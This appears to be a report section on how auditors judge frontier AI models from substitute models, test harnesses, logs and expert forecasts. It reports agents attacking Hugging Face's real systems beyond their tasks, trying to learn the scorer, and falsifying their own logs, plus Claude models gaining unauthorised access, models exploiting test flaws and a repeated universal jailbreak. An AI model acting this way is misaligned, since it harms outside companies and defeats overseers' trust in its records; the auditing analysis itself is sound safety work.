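OpenAI only partly addressed METR's request for clear criteria for classing a model as High. It said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not disclose them. This is a serious gap in the argument because o3 was already close to High. METR notes that o3 had beaten the expert level on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. So even if tests show that a copy altered for misuse is about as capable as o3, a small error could hide that the copy has reached High.

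Ten months later, OpenAI classed GPT-5.6 as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. Its models had passed the warning level on three of four tests, with ProtocolQA again the exception. The set of four tests had changed, and o3 fell short on one of the newer ones. This may explain why OpenAI treated the two models differently, but an outsider can't check that without the criteria.

### A version tuned for a leaderboard

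Developers can also alter a version to make it score better. When Meta released its open model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised second place on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. In its announcement, Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was tuned for conversation and was not the version whose weights people could download. The released model ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

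LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model had been customised to appeal to voters. We can't tell from the drop of 30 places how much worse the released model was, because neighbouring models on a leaderboard may have nearly equal ratings. Voters reward style as well as skill, so neither rank would help an auditor decide whether Maverick could assist with a cyberattack.

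In this case, the substitute and the deployed model had the same product name and release date, so an auditor could not have used either to tell them apart. Tests of the substitute overestimated the deployed model's performance. If a developer instead tuned one version to refuse more reliably in safety tests and released another, tests of the first would make the product look safer than it is. An auditor who receives a special version should ask what the developer tuned it for and run at least a few of the same tests on the released version.

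### Matching the harness to the claim

A model's score also depends on the harness. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) argues that testers should choose a harness to suit the claim they want to support.

Testers assessing a model's capability should use the strongest credible set-up, with the tools and budget a capable user would have. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated networks when the harness used compaction, which preserves the information a model needs during a long task. Testing without compaction would have understated the model's capability.

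The token budget can affect results as much as the software does. According to the playbook, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on AISI's simulated networks by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. If the figure is a relative gain, a model that completed 10 steps of an attack with the smaller budget might complete about 16 with the larger. An auditor shouldn't just add 59% as a margin, because it is the largest gain reported and doesn't cover budgets above 100 million tokens. For several models, the results above 10 million tokens are also less certain, because AISI averaged only five attempts there, compared with 15 at lower budgets.

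A low token limit could have concealed GPT-6.2 Astra's success on Zero Energy. The model's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that all 12 attempts succeeded and that the fastest cost about $50. At the same price per token, the fastest run would have used about 22 million tokens, so with a limit of 10 million, AISI might well have recorded 12 failures.

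AISI called its results a minimum, and noted that a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them. But the lack of defenders and a misconfigured router, which let the models reach protected systems more directly than AISI had intended, made the attack easier. The results are therefore a minimum for the models' performance on this network, and a real network could be harder to attack.

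When an attack works only some of the time, OpenAI suggests also reporting the expected cost per success. If an attempt costs $50 and succeeds 5% of the time, each success costs an attacker $1,000 on average, which may be cheap for a criminal group. Repeated attempts are less practical when each one risks detection. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the hacking version of gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the challenges in the hardest set. They thought this might be feasible for someone searching public code for weaknesses, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system.

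To compare models, OpenAI recommends keeping the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and using a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses. METR does this when it measures time horizons, and it retested models when it changed its tasks and software. An auditor working with a substitute should measure the substitute's own score, S, with the strongest set-up, and the gap between the models, G, under equal conditions.

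To support a claim about safeguards, testers must use the strongest attack that the relevant adversary could credibly make. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts found a universal jailbreak and built a harness that kept reapplying it throughout a conversation, even after the system had blocked a request. A tester who used the jailbreak only once might have judged the safeguards stronger than they were. OpenAI adds that testing with too large a budget can exaggerate the danger.

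A powerful harness can also inflate a capability score if the model cheats. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after staff examined the successful runs and disallowed those that exploited flaws in the tests. If an auditor had checked the deployed model's runs for cheating but not the substitute's, the comparison could have been wrong by a factor of two.

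Developers may sell the same weights with different amounts of computation. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with additional computation running in parallel, and OpenAI generally treats the ordinary version's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's. It tests Pro separately when it thinks the extra computation could materially change the risk. An auditor would want to know how OpenAI decides this, because Pro might be able to complete a dangerous task that the ordinary version narrowly fails.

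In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, which cover most use, and capability tests at the highest, to get "an upper bound of capabilities". Its June system card had described its capability evaluations as a lower bound, because more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or a different harness could draw out more. The June description is safer to rely on when claiming that a model can't do something, because someone with a better harness could get more from the same weights than the developer's test did, even at the highest reasoning setting.

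## Judging a model from documents and logs, without testing it

An auditor who can't run a model, or any substitute for it, has to rely on records and on what the company's staff say. The records may come from the deployed model itself, in which case the auditor doesn't have to estimate how a substitute differs from it. But the auditor didn't choose the circumstances in which the model acted and can't change them to see what it would have done otherwise. The company also usually decides which records to provide. METR worked largely this way in several assessments at OpenAI and Anthropic in the second half of 2026.

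### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software, some of them attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The models in the test included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model". The test involved tens of thousands of agents, each a separate run of a model working on its own with tools. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another.

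OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report what they found in six days at the company, spread over three visits. Their main sources were more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for each other on a shared message board, and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works.

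They established from these that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Agents joined even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the main motive was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

After the first visit, the researchers had questions about how OpenAI had put the datasets together, and after the second they pointed out gaps. OpenAI then gave them a more comprehensive set of transcripts. On the third visit they also learned that a term they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name. If they had stopped after the two days originally planned, they would have had less data and might have published that mistake.

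Even the final datasets left out a small fraction of the relevant activity. Three people could not read all the material, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. One of their automatic classifiers had so much trouble distinguishing two kinds of message that they combined the categories.

The agents had also tried to tamper with the logs. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, which would be about 90 out of 1,300, though all the alterations they saw were small. When a model can alter its log, auditors need a second record that it can't change, because the log is no longer the independent record of the model's actions that they usually take it to be.

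### What transcripts can and cannot show

Transcripts are good evidence of what happened because they can show which agents took part, in what order, and what each one wrote before it acted. An auditor who only tested the models afterwards might never have discovered that hundreds of them could organise themselves this way, because few testers would think to run so many agents at once.

It is much harder to infer a model's propensity from a transcript. Of the 1,200 agents that used the board, 700 (about 58%) joined the attack, but that isn't the rate at which these models attack outside companies. Some agents may have finished before the attack began. According to Wijk and colleagues, the vast majority of those active on the board that afternoon took part, so the rate among agents with the opportunity was higher than 58%. The rate among all the agents OpenAI launched was far lower.

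The agents also influenced each other. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents whose runs the researchers sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to this agent (30%, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 49%). The 700 decisions to join were therefore far from independent, and statistically the attack is closer to one observation than to 700. If OpenAI had run the same test again, there might have been no attack or a larger one.

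We can't tell from the transcripts why it happened either. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, which the benchmark's developers had included by mistake. This suggests that the faulty tasks contributed, but to find out how much, testers would have to give the same models the same tasks with the faults repaired. Agents also believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI had not set up that check. The transcripts don't show whether the agents would have left Hugging Face alone if they had known this.

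The chains of thought contain reasons for joining, but the sabotage tests of Claude Mythos Preview showed that a model's output doesn't always match its written reasoning. An auditor should therefore treat a stated reason as a hypothesis to test.

Testers could give a single agent a copy of the message board as it stood shortly before the attack, without any connection to real systems, and repeat this a few hundred times. They could change one thing at a time, such as whether the task was solvable or whether an instruction ruled out attacking other companies. This would measure how often one agent joins an attack that others have planned. Measuring how often a group of agents comes up with such a plan would require many runs of the whole group.

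The test would also need the same weights, so it is possible only if the developer kept them. Wijk and colleagues ran additional experiments during the investigation, but they relied mainly on records of what the agents had done in July. An experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol gives direct evidence about Sol, but Sol would probably be a poor substitute for the internal model, because OpenAI's name for that model suggests that it is unusually persistent. Persistence could well affect whether an agent gives up on an impossible task or looks for a way around it.

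Logs are weakest as evidence that something did not happen. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic found these incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August, while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident in those transcripts.

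Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

That result is reassuring, but four known incidents are too few to show how sensitive the search was. A search that catches each incident only 47% of the time would still catch all four about one time in 20 (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Even if Anthropic had designed the search without knowing about these four, an auditor could be 95% confident only that it catches at least about half of such incidents. Anthropic did know about them, which made the test easier to pass. A better check would be to plant a few hundred artificial incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

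### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI, which is a question about a company rather than a single model. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to METR's summary of the assessment, Anthropic provided data on training and computation, benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own analyses and forecasts, and interviews with staff.

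METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. It compared how fast the index had risen in two periods:

acceleration = points per year since October 2025 / points per year before October 2025

The result was that Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At the old rate, that year's progress would have taken about two years. METR judged overall that the pace had roughly doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. This range is wider because it also reflects METR's doubts about whether the index measures the right thing.

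The acceleration ratio depends as much on the earlier period as on the later one. According to Infobae, METR cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal rate was 20% higher than METR measured, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement. METR also listed reasons the estimate could be too low, including the chance that automating more research tasks will speed up progress further.

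METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It estimated that about 80% of the current acceleration came from the use of AI, but stressed that the estimate was very uncertain. If 80% is right, AI accounted for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate.

Benchmark scores can't provide that breakdown because they show how good each model is, not what made it better, so METR had to rely partly on what Anthropic's staff said. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, and had already found reasons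 to doubt the size of self-reported gains in its own survey (METR, 2026).

A figure of 12 for individuals doesn't contradict a figure of 2 for the company. Suppose half of the time needed to improve a model goes on things that staff can't speed up, such as waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the other half 12 times faster, the whole process speeds up by

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8

This is only an illustration, since nobody outside Anthropic knows the real split. But it shows why an auditor can infer little about the company's overall pace from the polls without also knowing what limits that pace. METR found no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, though it was not confident, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

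An auditor with only Anthropic's published figures would have been in a weaker position. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 to conclude that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. His calculation assumes that each line of code is as good, and as concise, as before AI agents wrote much of it. If the new lines were worth half as much, the eightfold increase in code would count as only a fourfold increase. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion, and they could not settle the matter from the published figures.

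### The picture with and without internal models

The most recent evidence in METR's estimate came from models that the public could not use. Anthropic finished training three of them, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7. METR said its figure was higher because it had added data from newer unreleased models.

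Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the internal models matter more than those two numbers suggest. He writes that someone who looks only at public models can make a case that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and has otherwise continued at the same rate. He thinks the internal models rule this out.

An invented example shows why recent models matter so much here. Suppose an index had been rising by 15 points a year until October 2025. In one version, a breakthrough in April 2026 adds 12 points at once, and progress otherwise continues at 15 points a year. In the other, progress speeds up to 28.5 points a year from October 2025. The totals hardly differ by October 2026, when the index has risen by 27 points in the first version and 28.5 in the second. By October 2027 it has risen by 42 or 57. To tell the versions apart sooner, an auditor has to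 look at the months after the breakthrough. From then until October 2026, the index rises by 7.5 points in the first version and about 14 in the second.

Models that Anthropic finished between July and October provide this kind of evidence, but public models may not provide it for some months. If the rate has not changed, an auditor can project from the latest public model using the old trend. If the rate has doubled, that projection will fall further short each month, and the auditor will need a much larger margin.

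The evidence for the faster trend is still thin. Three models released by one company within about three months probably share many of the same improvements, so they aren't independent checks. The earlier estimate of 1.7 lies within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the increase is smaller than the uncertainty in the new estimate. The new models make a lasting acceleration more plausible than a single jump, but they don't prove it.

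METR relied on Anthropic for the scores of these unreleased models. It could test one of them itself because, according to Mowshowitz, the early version of Mythos 5.2 it received was an early Model 3. When METR can run a model, it can repeat some of the developer's benchmarks and look for cheating, which has changed its results by a factor of two or more in the past. For Model 4, outsiders have only Anthropic's scores.

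METR's main question was how much faster a company of several thousand people works because of Model 4. Testing the model would not have answered this, because a test can only show what a model does when a tester gives it a task. Tests would have helped more with the doubt about tasks that are hard to check. Two weeks later, Kinniment and colleagues published tests in which public models did badly at work that needs judgement. If Model 4 had done much better at the same work, the acceleration would probably extend beyond the tasks in the index, but if it had done equally badly, there would be more reason to think that the index exaggerates.

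### METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic regularly publishes its own assessment of the risks from its models and asks outsiders to review parts of it. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the period to 15 July and has separate sections on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low", and disclosed Model 2, which it had no plans to release.

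METR reviewed the first two sections with very different access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, they agreed that the risk was low but questioned Anthropic's method.

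Two of the eight main claims in Anthropic's argument are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned in ways Anthropic has failed to notice. Anthropic supports the second claim with how it trained and tested the current models, and with its experience of earlier models and of training processes it deliberately designed to go wrong. That experience comes from substitutes, so an auditor would need evidence that the differences in training don't matter.

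Someone who reads only the report can check whether the conclusion follows from the claims and whether Anthropic has overlooked a way for things to go wrong, but not whether the claims are true. If Anthropic's tests missed a covert capability, the report would read the same as if there were none. METR could have run its own tests of Mythos 5 or Model 2 to look for one. That would have left some doubt, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its own argument.

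METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's Risk Report with access to the private version of the report and the data from METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that the public report "overall understates" how much acceleration was taking place.

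*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private statements. Publicly, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

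The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate. But it left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was about it, so a reader might reasonably have thought the estimate was 1.3 or 1.5. METR could correct this impression without testing a model, but only because it had seen the private version.

Anthropic faced the same question again in November, when it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic could not be confident of this so soon after METR's estimate. That estimate covers a period when Anthropic's staff used Model 4, and Mythos 5.2 comes from Model 3, so his objection itself requires inferring from one model to another. He thinks the two are fairly close in capability. That makes his doubt reasonable, but it doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 alone would have produced the same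 acceleration.

An earlier review shows more directly what testing can add. METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, which argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before it became fully automated.

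METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. The absence of public reports is weaker evidence than the tests, since a company might not announce such automation. The report's conclusion was probably right even though its argument was poor, and METR needed evidence from outside the report to determine that.

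METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, took a different approach to assessing whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating without permission. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. An auditor with such access can test how a model behaves in situations that have never come up in the company's logs, such as an agent finding a way to copy itself. However, the assessment covered only the four weeks to 16 March, and each company has since trained new models or may have done so. The models METR examined would be older substitutes in a judgement about those new models.

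### Redaction as a limit on outside checking

Companies let METR see confidential information on condition that they can remove some of it from what METR publishes. This condition affected some assessments much more than others.

| Assessment | Company's rights over the text | Effect on what METR published |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Redaction | No important redactions beyond those noted in the report |
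| Hugging Face attack | Redaction of non-public information | No important redactions beyond those noted in the report |
| August report, misalignment | Veto and redaction | No redactions |
| August report, automated research | Redaction of non-public information | METR describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions |
| Acceleration at Anthropic | Redaction of non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

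In the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30 verbatim, and they paraphrased some of the others. A reader can still follow most of the argument, but has to trust the paraphrases. That trust matters most where the original wording is ambiguous, and the researchers say they were sometimes unsure what part of a passage meant.

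The redactions in the acceleration assessment are much more serious. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say that important evidence was missing, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and METR's own researchers disagreed about some of it, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports. An outside expert might have sided with the minority. Without the evidence, nobody else can tell whether the majority was right, and METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

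Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk that METR was worried about.

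This is a good reason to withhold the details of a training method. It is a weaker reason to withhold the size of an effect, though a competitor could use even that to decide which method to try. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, so it had a financial interest in how outsiders saw its progress. It's unclear whether it would have gained more from seeming to progress quickly or slowly, because rapid progress may attract investors but also alarm regulators. A second assessor with the same access could check METR's reading of the evidence without any of it becoming public.

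Outside assessors face other pressures besides redaction. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but it accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth. Wijk and colleagues also write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They say that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but that they stand by their conclusions. This problem will always arise when an assessor needs the company's permission to see any evidence. Being able to test a public model without asking gives an assessor less reason to worry about the company's reaction.

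Even an assessor with good access may depend on statements that it can't publish or verify. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on internal evaluations, monitoring and survey results that the public could not see. Anthropic had shared some of this material with METR through other work, but METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

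The agreement that Apollo Research signed with OpenAI in November deals with part of this problem. Under the terms Mowshowitz sets out, OpenAI can request redactions, including of the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

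Apollo will use both records and tests. One claim it plans to assess is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developer during internal use, which requires searching records of that use. Another is that testers' strong attempts to provoke subversion fail. If Apollo finds something suspicious in a log, its access to unreleased models may let it recreate the situation with the same model, change one detail and see whether the behaviour goes away.

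## How accurate expert judgement of AI capabilities has been

METR relied on judgement rather than measurement when it estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. Auditors make similar judgements when they choose a margin for a substitute, because they rarely have the 19 past pairs that a 95% bound requires. How much to trust such a judgement depends on how it was made and how often similar ones have been right.

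### How structured elicitation works

Structured expert elicitation is a procedure for getting estimates that people can later check, which isn't possible when an auditor simply asks an expert whether a model is dangerous. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use it in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* to estimate how much AI adds to the harm from cyberattacks.

They first break an attack scenario into quantities to estimate, such as how many groups would try it and how likely each step is to succeed. They then ask about one quantity at a time, for a model of stated ability. For example, they ask how likely a criminal group with full access to a model is to develop a given kind of malware if a certain task is the hardest coding task the model can solve. "Can solve" means that the model succeeds more than nine times in ten. They repeat the question for roughly five tasks of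 increasing difficulty, so that an auditor can later convert a new model's test score into an estimate of risk.

The experts receive evidence such as incident reports and the historical frequency of similar attacks. Each then works alone and gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. Working alone makes them less likely to follow whoever speaks first. The experts then discuss their estimates, while experienced forecasters question their reasons. Afterwards the experts can revise their numbers, and the organisers combine only these second estimates.

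The method of combining experts' estimates can change the result. In an invented example, a checkpoint solves 20% of a set of tasks and the threshold is 50%. Five experts estimate the probability that the remaining training will add more than 30 points. Their answers are 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 32%, so the median is 5% but the mean is 10%. Murray and colleagues run simulations that draw on one randomly chosen expert at a time, which would give 10% here. An auditor who saw only the median wouldn't know that one expert was much more worried than the rest, perhaps because that expert knew more about the training.

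Murray and colleagues tested one part of their process by secretly changing three of the 12 probabilities that a cybersecurity expert was reviewing, along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert and three altered figures, and noticing a wrong probability is easier than estimating one accurately.

With this procedure, one risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, and few people know both AI and the relevant field well. Murray and colleagues therefore also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts. Its estimates closely followed those of one of two human groups. But they point out that two methods can agree and both be wrong, so checking accuracy requires comparing the estimates with outcomes.

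### Calibration

An expert is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and if about 90% of the ranges they give with 90% confidence contain the true value.

Suppose an expert gives 90% ranges for the scores of 20 models, and six scores fall outside them. A calibrated expert would miss two on average, and would miss six or more only about one time in 90, so this expert's ranges are probably too narrow. This calculation assumes that the misses are independent, but one unexpected advance in training could have caused all six. Shorter records are much less informative. With only five forecasts, even a calibrated expert has a 41% chance of missing at least once.

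An expert can be perfectly calibrated without helping an auditor decide which models will cross a threshold. For example, if 30% of models cross it, an expert who gives every model a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated.

Conversely, a judge can rank models well but score them too high or too low. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI judge with three human experts, who agreed closely with each other. The judge ranked the results in a broadly similar order to the experts, but on a 100-point scale it scored models' resistance to manipulation about 24 points higher and the harmfulness of their answers about 18 points higher. If the experts were right, the first error makes models look safer than they are and the second makes them look more dangerous. Jin and colleagues use the judge only for ranking.

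### Forecasts of test scores and of practical help

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI scientists, economists and other specialists what accuracy the best model would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025.

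The experts' forecast was too low, because the question was about the best score and the institute says the answer will be at least 33%. This holds even though the benchmark's problems change over time and later models could score lower on newer sets. But a reader commented under the post that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in 20. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for any single result, but the best of many results on small sets tends to be a lucky one. The experts were probably less wrong about the underlying skill than the gap between 14% and 33% suggests.

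In earlier work, the Forecasting Research Institute found that specialists and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY.

Experts and forecasters made a larger error about biological risk. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most thought this would not happen until after 2030. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

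The mistake also affected the experts' estimates of danger. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the top team. An auditor who used the 0.3% after o3's release would have relied on a fifth of the experts' estimate for a world with such a model. The experts might have lowered the 1.5% after seeing a model match the top team without an epidemic following, but the auditor would have had to ask them to find out.

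In another study the forecasters made the opposite mistake. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to do laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen group could also use AI models. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three main tasks.

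| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The AI group had about 77 novices, so 5.2% is four people, and a 95% interval for the true rate is about 1% to 13%. Chance therefore doesn't explain why the forecasts for that group were too high. It could explain some of the difference between virologists and superforecasters, since only 17 virologists took part. Still, the results give no sign that knowing the laboratory work made people better at predicting how much AI would help with it.

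Experts underestimated how well models would do on tests, and then overestimated how much models would help people in a laboratory. An auditor therefore can't correct expert estimates by always raising them, and needs a record of forecasts about the same kind of outcome.

Of the 65 people who answered a second survey after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their views also moved closer together, but they had seen each other's forecasts as well as the result, so we can't tell how much of the convergence came from the result.

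### How well developers judge their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people judge AI better when they use it every day for work they know well. The study, run at METR, gave 16 software developers 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the researchers randomly assigned whether the developer could use AI.

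The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and after doing the tasks they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. A task that took an hour without AI would have taken about 71 minutes with it, compared with the 48 minutes implied by the developers' later estimate.

Those results apply to early-2025 tools and to experienced developers working on familiar projects. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both intervals include zero, ranging from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones.

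METR considers these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. Suppose a developer has 100 one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for 40 of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 20 hours out of 100, or 20%. If the developer holds back 30 of the 40 tasks where AI helps, researchers measure a saving of only 5 hours out of 70, or about 7%.

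METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more developers from taking part. Some who took part worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but can't say by how much. The second trial therefore can't show whether developers have become better at judging their own speed.

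In early 2026, METR also asked 349 technical workers how much they gained from using AI. The median worker reported being three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on which of three questions METR used. The difference may be partly because people use AI for tasks that otherwise wouldn't have been worth doing. For example, a researcher might build an elaborate chart in an hour instead of a week, even though the chart adds little to the project.

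The same workers estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding a slowdown. The trial studied different people and a different question, so the two results could both be right. But METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. These results support METR's decision to give little weight to the staff polls at Anthropic. METR suggests that companies define the question more carefully and ask managers or productivity researchers, who may have a more objective view.

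Researchers can also estimate time savings from records of the work. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), an AI judge read coding transcripts from seven METR staff and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The method probably overestimates the overall benefit, because transcripts leave out work that people did without AI and specialists would have done their own tasks faster than a typical engineer. METR could check the judge against only 34 known times.

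### Predicting ability from transcripts of easy tasks

Transcripts may also help when a benchmark's scores no longer separate the best models, as with the two snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether a judge can tell such models apart by reading how they solved the tasks.

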